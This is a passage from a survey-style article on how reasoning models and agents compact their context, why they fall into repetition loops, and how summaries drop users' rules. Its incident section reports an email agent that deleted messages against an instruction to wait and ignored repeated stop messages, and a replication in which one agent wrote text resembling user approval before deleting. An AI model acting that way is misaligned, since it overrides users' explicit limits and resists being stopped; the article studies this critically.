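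One explanation Aghajohari and colleagues offer is that models learn from human reasoning, in which people often restate the results they need next. This fits competition maths well, since a solution tends to narrow down to a few quantities. Conversations with users don't tend to narrow in this way, and a rule given at the start may not come up again for hours.

They also looked for tasks that would defeat the method. In a crossword, every word already found restricts the ones still missing, so the model needs the whole grid. On 7 × 7 puzzles, the untrained models did about as well with the cuts as without them, but on 14 × 14 puzzles they did worse with the cuts.

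How much text must survive each cut depends on the model and the length of its reasoning. For the R1-Distill models with chunks of 8,000 tokens, accuracy hardly changed whether 1,000 or 7,000 tokens survived. Qwen3, which has a much longer window and reasons at greater length, did better on maths and programming when more text survived. When chunks were only 2,000 tokens long and 1,000 survived, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget. Training in similar conditions raised the smallest model above its original accuracy, but it remained less accurate than the versions with longer chunks.

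Aghajohari and colleagues also say their approach could never work for finding facts in a long text, where the answer may depend on any part of it. Keeping only the last few thousand tokens is a poor way to do that, but a model can also choose what to keep.

### Carrying over a summary

In the InftyThink method, the model ends each round of reasoning with a summary, and the next round begins with only the question and that summary. The original 2025 version trained the model to do this by imitating prepared examples. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept that as a first stage and added reinforcement learning. The examples contained about 6,000 tokens of reasoning per round and summaries of at most 1,000 tokens, but the model decides when to stop and summarise.

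In one version of the training, only a correct final answer earns a reward. In another, the reward for a correct answer also depends on the number of rounds n:

R = 1 − ((n − 1)/5)²

A correct answer is worth 1 after one round, 0.96 after two, 0.84 after three, 0.64 after four and 0.36 after five, the maximum number of rounds. A wrong answer is always worth 0.

With the simpler reward, R1-Distill 1.5B improved from 29.5% to 50.9% on AIME 2024, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the full reasoning in context reached 38.8%. The summarising model wrote more tokens on average (23,400 compared with 18,300) but took less time per problem (103 seconds compared with 175). With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, its advantage in accuracy was only two points, 52.3% compared with 50.3%.

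Rewarding the model for using fewer rounds cut the time to 58 seconds, with accuracy at 44.0%. When Yan and colleagues tried formulas that penalised extra rounds more steeply, the model learned to stop too early and its accuracy dropped late in training.

To find out what the model had learned about summarising, they replaced its summaries with ones written by another model. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4% before reinforcement learning, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.4% afterwards. Cutting after a fixed 5,000 tokens instead of letting the model choose also lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each difference is less than one problem. But results on two other competitions changed in the same direction, which suggests that the trained model writes summaries suited to its own way of continuing.

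Yan and colleagues also report higher scores than Delethink on AIME 2024 and 2025 throughout training. This is weaker evidence that carrying over a summary works better than carrying over the last tokens. They copied Delethink's results from its paper, and their own model had an extra stage of training on worked solutions, which Delethink doesn't use. A direct test would give both models the same preparation and change only what they carry over.

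Keeping raw tokens preserves the exact wording of the latest steps and avoids the errors a summary could introduce. A summary can include information from the first round onward and leave out dead ends, but the model loses whatever the summary omits, as with repeated rewriting.

### A memory for long documents

In *MemAgent*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to read documents far longer than their context window. The model reads the text in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, it rewrites a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, replacing the previous version. It can see the question at every step, and at the end it answers using only the question and the memory. Training rewards a correct answer and applies that reward to all the earlier memory rewrites too.

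The table compares the trained MemAgent model with a model of the same size whose window is a million tokens, so that it could take in every document listed here at once:

| Length of the text | MemAgent, 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-14B with a million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tokens | 80.5% | 60.2% |
| 112,000 tokens | 81.3% | 50.0% |
| 448,000 tokens | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| 896,000 tokens | 75.8% | 0% |

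At 3.5 million tokens, MemAgent still answered 71.1% of the questions correctly, although it had rewritten its memory about 700 times. If overwritten facts caused the entire drop from 80.5%, each rewrite would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of losing needed information. Accuracy did not fall when Yu and colleagues put one of the key facts at the beginning, where it had to survive the most rewrites.

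Without reinforcement learning, the same procedure did better than giving the model the whole text, but its accuracy still fell considerably as the text grew.

So a model can find facts in a long text without keeping the text if it is given the question before it starts to read. It can then judge each passage by whether it helps answer the question. A model in a long chat doesn't have the user's next question, so it has much less information for choosing what to keep.

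### Coding agents that summarise themselves

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, trains its model Composer to summarize its work and continue from the summary. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, describes the process. The model works until its context reaches a fixed length, and the software then prompts it for a summary. The model reasons about what to include, writes the summary, and resumes work from it and some stored details, such as the plan and the remaining tasks. All the tokens the model produces, including the summaries, share the final reward, so training discourages summaries that lose critical information.

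Cassano and Rush compared this with a carefully written prompt that had nearly a dozen sections on what to include. That prompt produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. The trained model needed little more than "Please summarize the conversation" and wrote about 1,000 tokens. It also halved the errors that compaction caused, whether the software cut at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. These results come from Cursor's own benchmark.

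In one example, Composer had to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor. It worked for 170 turns and condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000. The published summary begins with the user's goal and includes the instruction to use a particular file for drawing. But that file also writes the images the task requires, so the model would probably have failed if it had forgotten the instruction. The example doesn't show whether a summary would keep a rule that has no effect on success.

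Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, separated the effect of practising with cuts from the effect of training the summaries themselves. They trained two coding models from the GLM family and tested them on 200 real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) and on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0). Every model in this table had to work with compaction during the test:

| Reinforcement learning | GLM-4.7-Flash, bugs | GLM-4.7-Flash, command line | GLM-4.5-Air, bugs | GLM-4.5-Air, command line |
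|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| Without cuts | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| With cuts, summaries untrained | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| With cuts, summaries trained | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Ordinary training did not reliably prepare a model for compaction. After such training, GLM-4.7-Flash fixed 52.5% of the bugs when it worked in a single window, but only 48.2% when the software summarised its history. Training with cut histories helped it fix more bugs, and on the command-line tasks nearly all the improvement came from training the summaries. These summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, so Composer's short summaries are not a general result.

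The summary alone can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the working model and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the share of bugs fixed ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They also compared two versions of GLM-4.5-Air. The version trained to summarise fixed 66.4%, and the version trained without cuts, in a window twice as large, fixed 64.0%. However, the summarising version could write more in total because it could start afresh up to three times. Its developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open model.

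### What the training rewards

A side constraint is a standing rule about how to do a task, such as "don't change the database" or "explain every step in French". Whether it remains in the context after the history is cut depends on what the software keeps and what the model has been trained to write down.

| System | What remains after a cut | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delethink | Question, last part of the reasoning | Correct final answer |
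| InftyThink+ | Question, latest summary | Correct final answer, in one version with more for fewer rounds |
| MemAgent | Question, memory | Correct final answer |
| Composer | Summary, plan and remaining tasks | Correct, concise and well-engineered code, plus style, communication and tool use |
| CompactionRL | System prompt, summary, last two turns | Correct completion of the task |

None of the five describes a reward for keeping a user's rules. Composer comes closest. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for behavior such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. But Cursor set these standards, and they are the same for every user. Training would reward following one user's rule for one project only if the rule happened to match one of these standards or affected whether the code works.

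Suppose two summaries both lead to working code, but one leaves out "don't change the database" and the model then changes it. If the tests don't check the database, both attempts get the same score, so training doesn't favor the summary that includes the rule. If memory is limited, the rule also takes up space that could hold information that helps raise the score.

Yan and colleagues' mathematical definition of a good summary has the same gap. The best summary S minimises

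I(S; R | Q) − β I(S; A | Q),

where Q is the question, R is the reasoning so far and A is whether the final answer is correct. Each I measures how much S reveals about R or A to someone who already knows Q, and β sets the balance between them. The first term favours leaving things out, and the second favours keeping whatever bears on correctness. In InftyThink+ this does no harm to the user's rules, because they are part of the pinned question. But if an agent's only copy of a rule is in the history, and the rule has no bearing on correctness, the formula favours dropping it.

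In CompactionRL, the system prompt is kept word for word after a cut, but the user's original instruction survives only through the summary. The model is instructed to summarize the original goal, completed actions, observations, errors, the current state and next steps, but rules are not mentioned separately. Li and colleagues deliberately added no reward for summary quality, because a hand-made measure might miss details that help the model continue. That is a sensible way to get more tasks finished, but a user may care about a rule that doesn't help finish the task.

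## 2025–2026: Loops return in reasoning models

Long reasoning brought back endless repetition, which had nearly disappeared from chat models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) links the earlier decline to larger models and better instruction-tuning data (the examples that teach a model to answer requests). Models repeat themselves more when their training text is repetitive.

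Solutions in reasoning data often go back over earlier steps. A typical one restates the problem, checks a result, gives up on one approach and starts again. A model that learns to do this can also learn to do it when it shouldn't, and over tens of thousands of tokens even a rare loop has many chances to start.

*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared model types on 700 arithmetic and logic tasks chosen to provoke loops. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got stuck repeating sentences in 45% of tasks, while an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size did so in under 1%. Loops of digits, which long calculations such as square roots tend to produce, were about equally common in both (17% and 19%). Leading commercial models of 2025 looped much less often. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped in about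 5% of tasks, nearly always on digits.

### How often the models loop

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models 60 problems from the AIME competition and sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token span at least 20 times. When they tried a looser rule, a 10-token span appearing ten times, nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a solution that kept reusing a long expression.

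Most of these models are products of distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on text written by a larger teacher. At temperature 0, looping varied widely:

| Model | Parameters | Teacher | Responses that loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
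| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | – | 4% |

If the smaller OpenThinker3 had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop as often as the teacher, in about 4% of responses. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of responses to the 20 hardest and 13% of responses to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception because they often looped after finding the answer, repeatedly writing that they were about to present it, and they reached that point more often on easy problems.

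Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the table, but their totals include loops of digits. Their rate for repeated sentences fell from 45% to 36% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, and from 10% to 4% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found that larger models looped less in failed AIME solutions, where looping meant repeatedly returning to steps already found to be wrong. Larger models therefore probably loop less than smaller ones in the same family, although the differences between families are larger.

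### When the right step is hard to learn

In one AIME problem, twelve letters are randomly split into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the solver must find the probability that the last word in the alphabetical list contains G. Under greedy decoding, the small OpenThinker3 model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order and never got any further.

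Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and their Proposition 3.1 explains how ordinary training can produce it. Suppose that at some point in a solution the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. There are five possible next steps, and each is correct in a fifth of the training examples. The student can't distinguish these five kinds of example, so it has to use the same probabilities for all of them.

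Across the training data, each particular step then follows with probability 0.7/5 = 0.14, while going back follows with probability 0.3 every time. Training minimises the average loss

−0.3 log q(0) − 0.14 Σ log q(i),

where q(0) is the student's probability of going back and the sum runs over the five steps. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the minimum is at q(0) = 0.3 and q(i) = 0.14. The student has learned exactly how often the teacher goes back. Its only error is that it has spread the other 0.7 over five options.

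With greedy decoding, the teacher would always take the correct step, but the student always goes back, and it loops if it then reaches the same decision again. If the probability of going back is 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to make the student go back, because each gets a probability of only 0.23. With two, each gets 0.35, so the student moves on, but in the wrong direction half the time.

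The proposition assumes a student that ignores the context completely, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer with 85 million parameters. They trained it on walks through small maps, in which a path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At every point, the training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned which one to take and stopped looping. This matches the AIME results, where models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones.

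There is less evidence from real models. Pipis and colleagues took the solution to the letter problem, cut it just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 classified 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's as containing a useful insight. This result fits the explanation, but it comes from a single problem, and nobody has listed the options a real model confuses with each other.

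### Repeating the same mistake

In another solution, the model had to count eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake which implied that the last digit was 0, although 0 was not one of the allowed digits. It noticed the contradiction, started over and made the same mistake several more times.

To reproduce this, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one picked one of the five branches at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. A model that learned these walks perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and the same branch ranked first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Had the errors changed from one visit to the next, they would have done little harm, because a different branch would have ranked first each time. Under greedy decoding, the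 model visited the branch it chose most often about 12 times on average and found the goal in 44% of cases.

Self-conditioning, in which a model imitates the errors already in its context, could explain part of this. It can't explain all of it, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding never picks the second-ranked branch, so the model had no earlier choice of it to imitate.

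Pipis and colleagues removed these loops with a small change to the training data. Once a walk had tried a branch, they lowered that branch's probability by 0.1 on later visits and shared the difference among the untried branches. The retrained model never repeated a branch under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. Recognising when a solution has returned to the same decision would be much harder in real reasoning data.

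Whatever starts a loop, self-reinforcement makes it harder to leave. A model can learn this from very little repetition in its training data. When one in 1,000 training walks did nothing but loop between the start and the junction, the model's probability of going back rose from around 0.3 towards 1 as its own loop continued.

### Why a higher temperature only hides the fault

Developers of reasoning models usually recommend a fairly high temperature, and in the AIME tests this removed most of the looping. But the students' responses were still longer than their teacher's. The temperature formula shows why. Take the student above, which gives 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five steps, and suppose that every wrong choice leads back to the same decision:

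| Temperature | Probability of going back | Probability of the correct step | Average number of choices until the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 6.5 |

The student no longer loops at temperature 1, but it still needs about seven attempts, compared with 1.4 for its teacher. Raising the temperature further hardly helps, because it can only make the six options more equally likely. The probability of the correct step therefore never exceeds 1/6, and every other choice in the solution also becomes more random.

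The map experiments support this. When the training walks also explored wrong branches, the model averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student, and reached the goal before running out of tokens in 72% of cases. When the branches were equally likely and the model's errors were small, it averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for a perfect student. Pipis and colleagues therefore regard temperature as a reasonable fix for small errors and a stopgap for large ones. They suggest changing the training instead, such as by adding short hints at the points in a teacher's solution that are hard for the student.

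Randomness may also come too late to break a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, studied how a model gets out of one. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, a repeated token whose probability reaches 0.9 is the only candidate left, so the software has to pick it, which they call a lock. If the software first lowers the temperature to 0.7, a probability of about 0.82 is enough to cause a lock. In eleven models, half of the test sentences locked at every token after 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model.

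Sampling from the whole vocabulary always leaves some chance of escaping a loop, but the model may not escape before it reaches the token limit. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 tables, lists and other structured texts of up to 3,000 tokens. With the developer's recommended settings, 59 looped until the limit. Sampling from all tokens at the same temperature, 0.6, reduced this only to 53, while raising the temperature to 1 reduced it to 24. Repetition penalties can lower maths scores, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. One such penalty, DRY, barely affected scores in Weidmann and colleagues' test of a 70-billion-parameter model, but lowered them by 2.5 to 14.2 points in Chen and Wang's tests of smaller models.

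### Repeated ideas before repeated words

A reasoning loop often begins before the model repeats a sentence word for word. Duan and colleagues grouped a model's sentences by its internal state at each one. Before a verbatim loop, the model was already cycling through the same few groups in different words, often with many sentences that began with "Wait" or "But".

They used this to build an early warning system. For eight models, it detected 64–76% of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences before the exact repetition began. It also raised a false alarm on 24–34% of normal solutions. That is too many if every alarm stops the model, but it might be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check.

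### The parts of a network that sustain a loop

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on which parts of a network copy repeated text. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Some neurons in the middle layers respond to repeated patterns, and others in higher layers strengthen the copying.

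These parts don't always work together in the same way. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) studied three Pythia research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They gave the models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written texts, and 82% of the greedy continuations contained repetition. They then put two copies of each repeated passage into a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by following an example.

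The 1.4-billion-parameter model produced the same output in natural and prompted loops, but in different ways. Its confidence was high from the first repetition in the natural loops, while in the prompted ones it started low and rose as the copies accumulated. Two attention heads supported the repetition in both kinds of loop, and others did so in only one. Some heads worked against the prompted loops, but none worked strongly against the natural ones.

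The difference in confidence may come partly from the set-up, since Mahaut and Franzon selected natural prompts that led to loops and then moved the repeated passages out of their original context. They also estimated each head's contribution from its output instead of switching the head off, which suggests but does not prove that the heads cause the repetition. Still, a remedy for one kind of loop could easily fail to stop the other.

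### Changing a single neuron

Intervening directly is a stronger test. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when writing a long factual list. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then filled nearly half the list with "Volans".

The team looked for neurons that made the repeated token more probable. In E2B, reversing the effect of a single neuron removed all 13 loops from 128 responses. But these were the responses they had used to choose the neuron. On 96 responses to other prompts, the number of loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the change fixed five and caused three new ones. Larger changes worked better on the new prompts:

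| Gemma 4 model | What the team changed | Loops before (of 96) | Loops after (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts (subnetworks used for only some tokens) | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

In E4B, changing random neurons helped less than changing the chosen ones, so the choice of neurons mattered. In the 26B model, the chosen experts did no better than random ones. Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of the old ones, so these results provide little evidence about other tasks.

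The two-neuron change reduced looping but did not improve the lists, and E2B's share of correct items fell from 80% to 70%. With room for 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often stopped repeating exact phrases but kept revising the same episode title without reaching a final answer. Lazaridis and colleagues point out that suppressing repetition can't supply a fact the model lacks. In the terms of Pipis and colleagues, the correct step is still as hard as before.

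Training can suppress loops more thoroughly. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method called Antidoom, which finds the token that starts a loop and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that point. On an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B, it cut the loop rate on hard maths and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%. Lazaridis and colleagues tried it on Qwen3.5-4B, which had looped in 181 of 400 responses. Antidoom eliminated all 181 loops, whereas changing 100 neurons left 104, but 113 of the 181 responses still ran until the token limit. A longer training run left some loops and badly damaged the model's other abilities, and on Gemma 4 E4B the method brought no net improvement.

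### Cutting the loop out of the KV cache

A third approach leaves the model unchanged and removes the repeated text from its memory, the KV cache. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LoopGuard* that during a loop, some attention heads concentrate on the most recent text. Each repetition adds more entries to the cache for these heads to attend to. Methods that save memory by keeping the entries that receive the most attention can make the loop worse, because they keep the repeated text and delete the rest.

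LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for three signs of looping: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens with probabilities above 0.9. If at least two appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated passages from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, some of the recent text, and an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and the model continues generating.

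The team tested it on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and up to 2,500 tokens of output. They used two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. In one set, the model had to extract strictly formatted data from long news articles, and in the other it had to draft, correct and expand a text repeatedly.

| How the software managed the cache | Loops, formatted data | Loops, repeated revision |
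|---|---|---|
| Kept everything | 100% | 94–95% |
| StreamingLLM (first tokens and a sliding window) | 100% | 97–98% |
| Kept the tokens with the most attention | 100% | nearly 100% |
| LoopGuard | 1–2% | 2–3% |

The models looped almost every time even when the cache kept the whole text, so deletion did not cause the looping. Deletion alone does not stop it either, since constant pruning of the cache still left a loop rate of 80%. The software has to remove the repeated part after the loop has started.

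These figures probably overstate how well LoopGuard works, because a response counted as a loop only if it ran to at least 2,480 tokens. One that looped for a while and then stopped would not count. Xu, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that LoopGuard can miss loops that reword the same idea, which are common in reasoning. LoopGuard did not hurt performance on ordinary questions about long documents, scoring 53.6 compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

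LoopGuard can also delete the user's instructions. It protects only the first 32 tokens, which would cover a short request, but only scattered tokens would survive from the rest of the 500-token instruction in the earlier worked example. The loop tests measure variety and length, so a response that escaped its loop and ended normally could still have broken the user's instructions.

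## 2026: Summaries that drop the user's rules

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and can read email and execute commands. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting emails.

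Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts of 23 February and described the screenshot. It shows the agent trashing old emails in bulk with several commands, including one it labelled a "nuclear option". Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. The last three told the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to her Mac mini and shut it down there.

Yue wrote that the request had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The screenshot shows the deletions and the ignored messages but not the summary, so it can't confirm her explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later reply in which Yue was less certain. She had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed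 one.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the three stop messages, which were new. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers pointed out that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but Yue's messages all contained other words.

Accounts of the damage differ too. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

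### Rebuilding the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause such behaviour. They gave an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary, using the prompt that OpenClaw takes from the coding agent Pi. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

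| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated once | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues ran the agent up to the point of compaction 20 times, then continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." The zero in the first row therefore comes from 20 separate runs.

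The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). One summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. After a summary like that, "Continue" amounts to an order to delete. Pi's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, but summaries still dropped the rule.

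Restating the rule in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13. The rule was back in the window in these sessions, so its absence can't explain the deletions. One agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### ConPact

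Yue's instruction to wait was a side constraint, a standing rule about how to do the task. Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as applying until the user changes or withdraws it, or until its scope ends.

They distinguish five types of side constraint, which limit what the agent does, restrict the information it reveals, require a step in its work (such as searching the web before answering), settle a choice between equally good options (such as metric or imperial units), or set the form of its replies.

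Their test suite, ConPact, contains three rules of each type. The team took 50 texts of about 100,000 tokens from each of three sources (chats, tool use and research) and added each rule to the first user message, which makes 750 combinations per source. The rule usually began "For the rest of this session". Each chat text combined about 128 conversations between ordinary users and ChatGPT. Each tool-use text combined about seven jobs by an agent, and each research text followed one request through a long series of web searches.

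After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether a reader could still recover the rule. On 50 samples its verdicts matched those of a human annotator every time. The table shows how often the rule survived under six of the eight methods:

| What the software kept | Tool use | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five latest turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
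| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The average across all eight methods and three sources is 17%. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which received texts of 220,000 tokens, it is about 6%. Individual results range from 0% to 98%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

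Keeping the five latest turns almost always lost the rule because it was in the first message.

A dedicated section for constraints seems to help with some texts but not others. Pi's prompt did better than Anthropic's on tool use and research but worse on the chats. The chats consisted of 128 conversations by different people, which a real chat rarely would, and a rule attached to the first conversation may look like part of a finished task. But the open models also lost most of the rules in their research texts, which were unbroken.

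### How much the cut adds to fading

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in view, as earlier experiments on long conversations showed. Wang and colleagues measured behaviour in a way that makes it possible to compare the two effects. After compaction, the user makes a request to which the rule applies, and gpt-oss-120b chooses between an answer that follows the rule and one that breaks it. It would sometimes choose the right answer without the rule, so they correct for this:

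effective retention = (c − b) / (u − b)

Here c is the share of correct answers after compaction, b is the share with the full history but no rule, and u is the share when the rule comes right after the summary. A value of 1 means compaction did no harm, and 0 means the rule lost all its effect.

For the tool-use texts summarised by gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt, c was 58.5%, b 46.1% and u 98.3%. Effective retention was therefore 12.4/52.2, or 24%. With the full history and the rule still in place, the model chose the right answer 65.1% of the time. Using that figure for c gives a retention of 36%, so the rule had lost nearly two thirds of its effect before the software deleted anything.

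| Text | Full history, rule in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 36% | 24% |
| Research | 48% | 11% |
| Chats | 19% | 8% |

In a more realistic test, the model wrote its own reply or called a tool instead of choosing between two answers. The test used the tool-use texts and six rules whose violation is easy to detect. The model complied in 73.4% of cases with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. It acted as the rule required 27.8% of the time without the rule and 99.7% of the time when the rule came after the summary. The same formula gives 63% with the full history and 6% after compaction, so in this test compaction reduced compliance more than fading did.

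Compaction can even help a model that makes poor use of long inputs. With the full history, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied about as often when the rule was present (45.7%) as when it was absent (44.5%). After compaction, it complied 59.8% of the time, although fewer than a fifth of the summaries contained the rule. A rule that survives compaction is a few hundred tokens from the user's request instead of 100,000, which may account for much of the improvement.

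### What helps a rule survive a summary

Summaries keep the user's rules more often when the history is shorter. In tool-use texts of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, and it fell as the texts grew. The summaries hardly became longer. With Pi's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so the history went from about 19 times the length of the summary to about 158 times.

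Position matters as well. The table shows how often a rule survived in tool-use texts that gpt-oss-120b summarised with Pi's prompt:

| Position of the rule | History of 50,000 tokens | History of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues explain this by a rule's distance from the request to write a summary, which comes at the end of the history. A rule closer to the request is more likely to get into the summary. Halving the history brings the first message much closer to the request but hardly moves the last one. The opening, where users tend to put their most important instructions, is therefore the worst place for a rule in this test. Compacting earlier would help, but the software would then have to summarise more often, and each new summary could lose a rule.

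The wording of a rule has a smaller effect. Starting a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised how often it survived summarization from 9.1% to 22.0% when gpt-oss-120b used Anthropic's prompt, and from 24.4% to 38.3% when it used Pi's. Repeating a rule in several messages also helped, but most of the gain came from the first ten repetitions and almost none came after 30.

Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to the summarising prompt to preserve every lasting requirement from the user. The share of rules that survived in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3. The summaries still lost most of the rules.

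### Rules from real work

ConPact's artificial rules are unrelated to the surrounding work, which may make them unusually easy to drop. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 rules from real bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, along with the records of agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of these rules. Keeping the five latest turns preserved 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a rule while they worked.

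The effect on behaviour was smaller here. LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting individual tokens, preserved only 0.8% of these rules. The model still chose the compliant answer in 80.2% of cases, compared with 97.6% when the rule came after the shortened text. Many of the rules probably require what a careful programmer would do anyway, or had already influenced the work described in the shortened history.

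*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found far less loss in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept about 81% of the 269 constraints that users had given. Among these constraints, the summaries lost only 6.2% of descriptions of what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Yue's instruction belongs with the last two groups, so the 81% figure overstates how often summaries keep rules like hers.

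Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, studied the safety rules in 20 sets of instructions that developers had written for real agents. Using Claude Code's summarising prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of these rules after one round of summarising and 10% after five.

### Company rules in seven models

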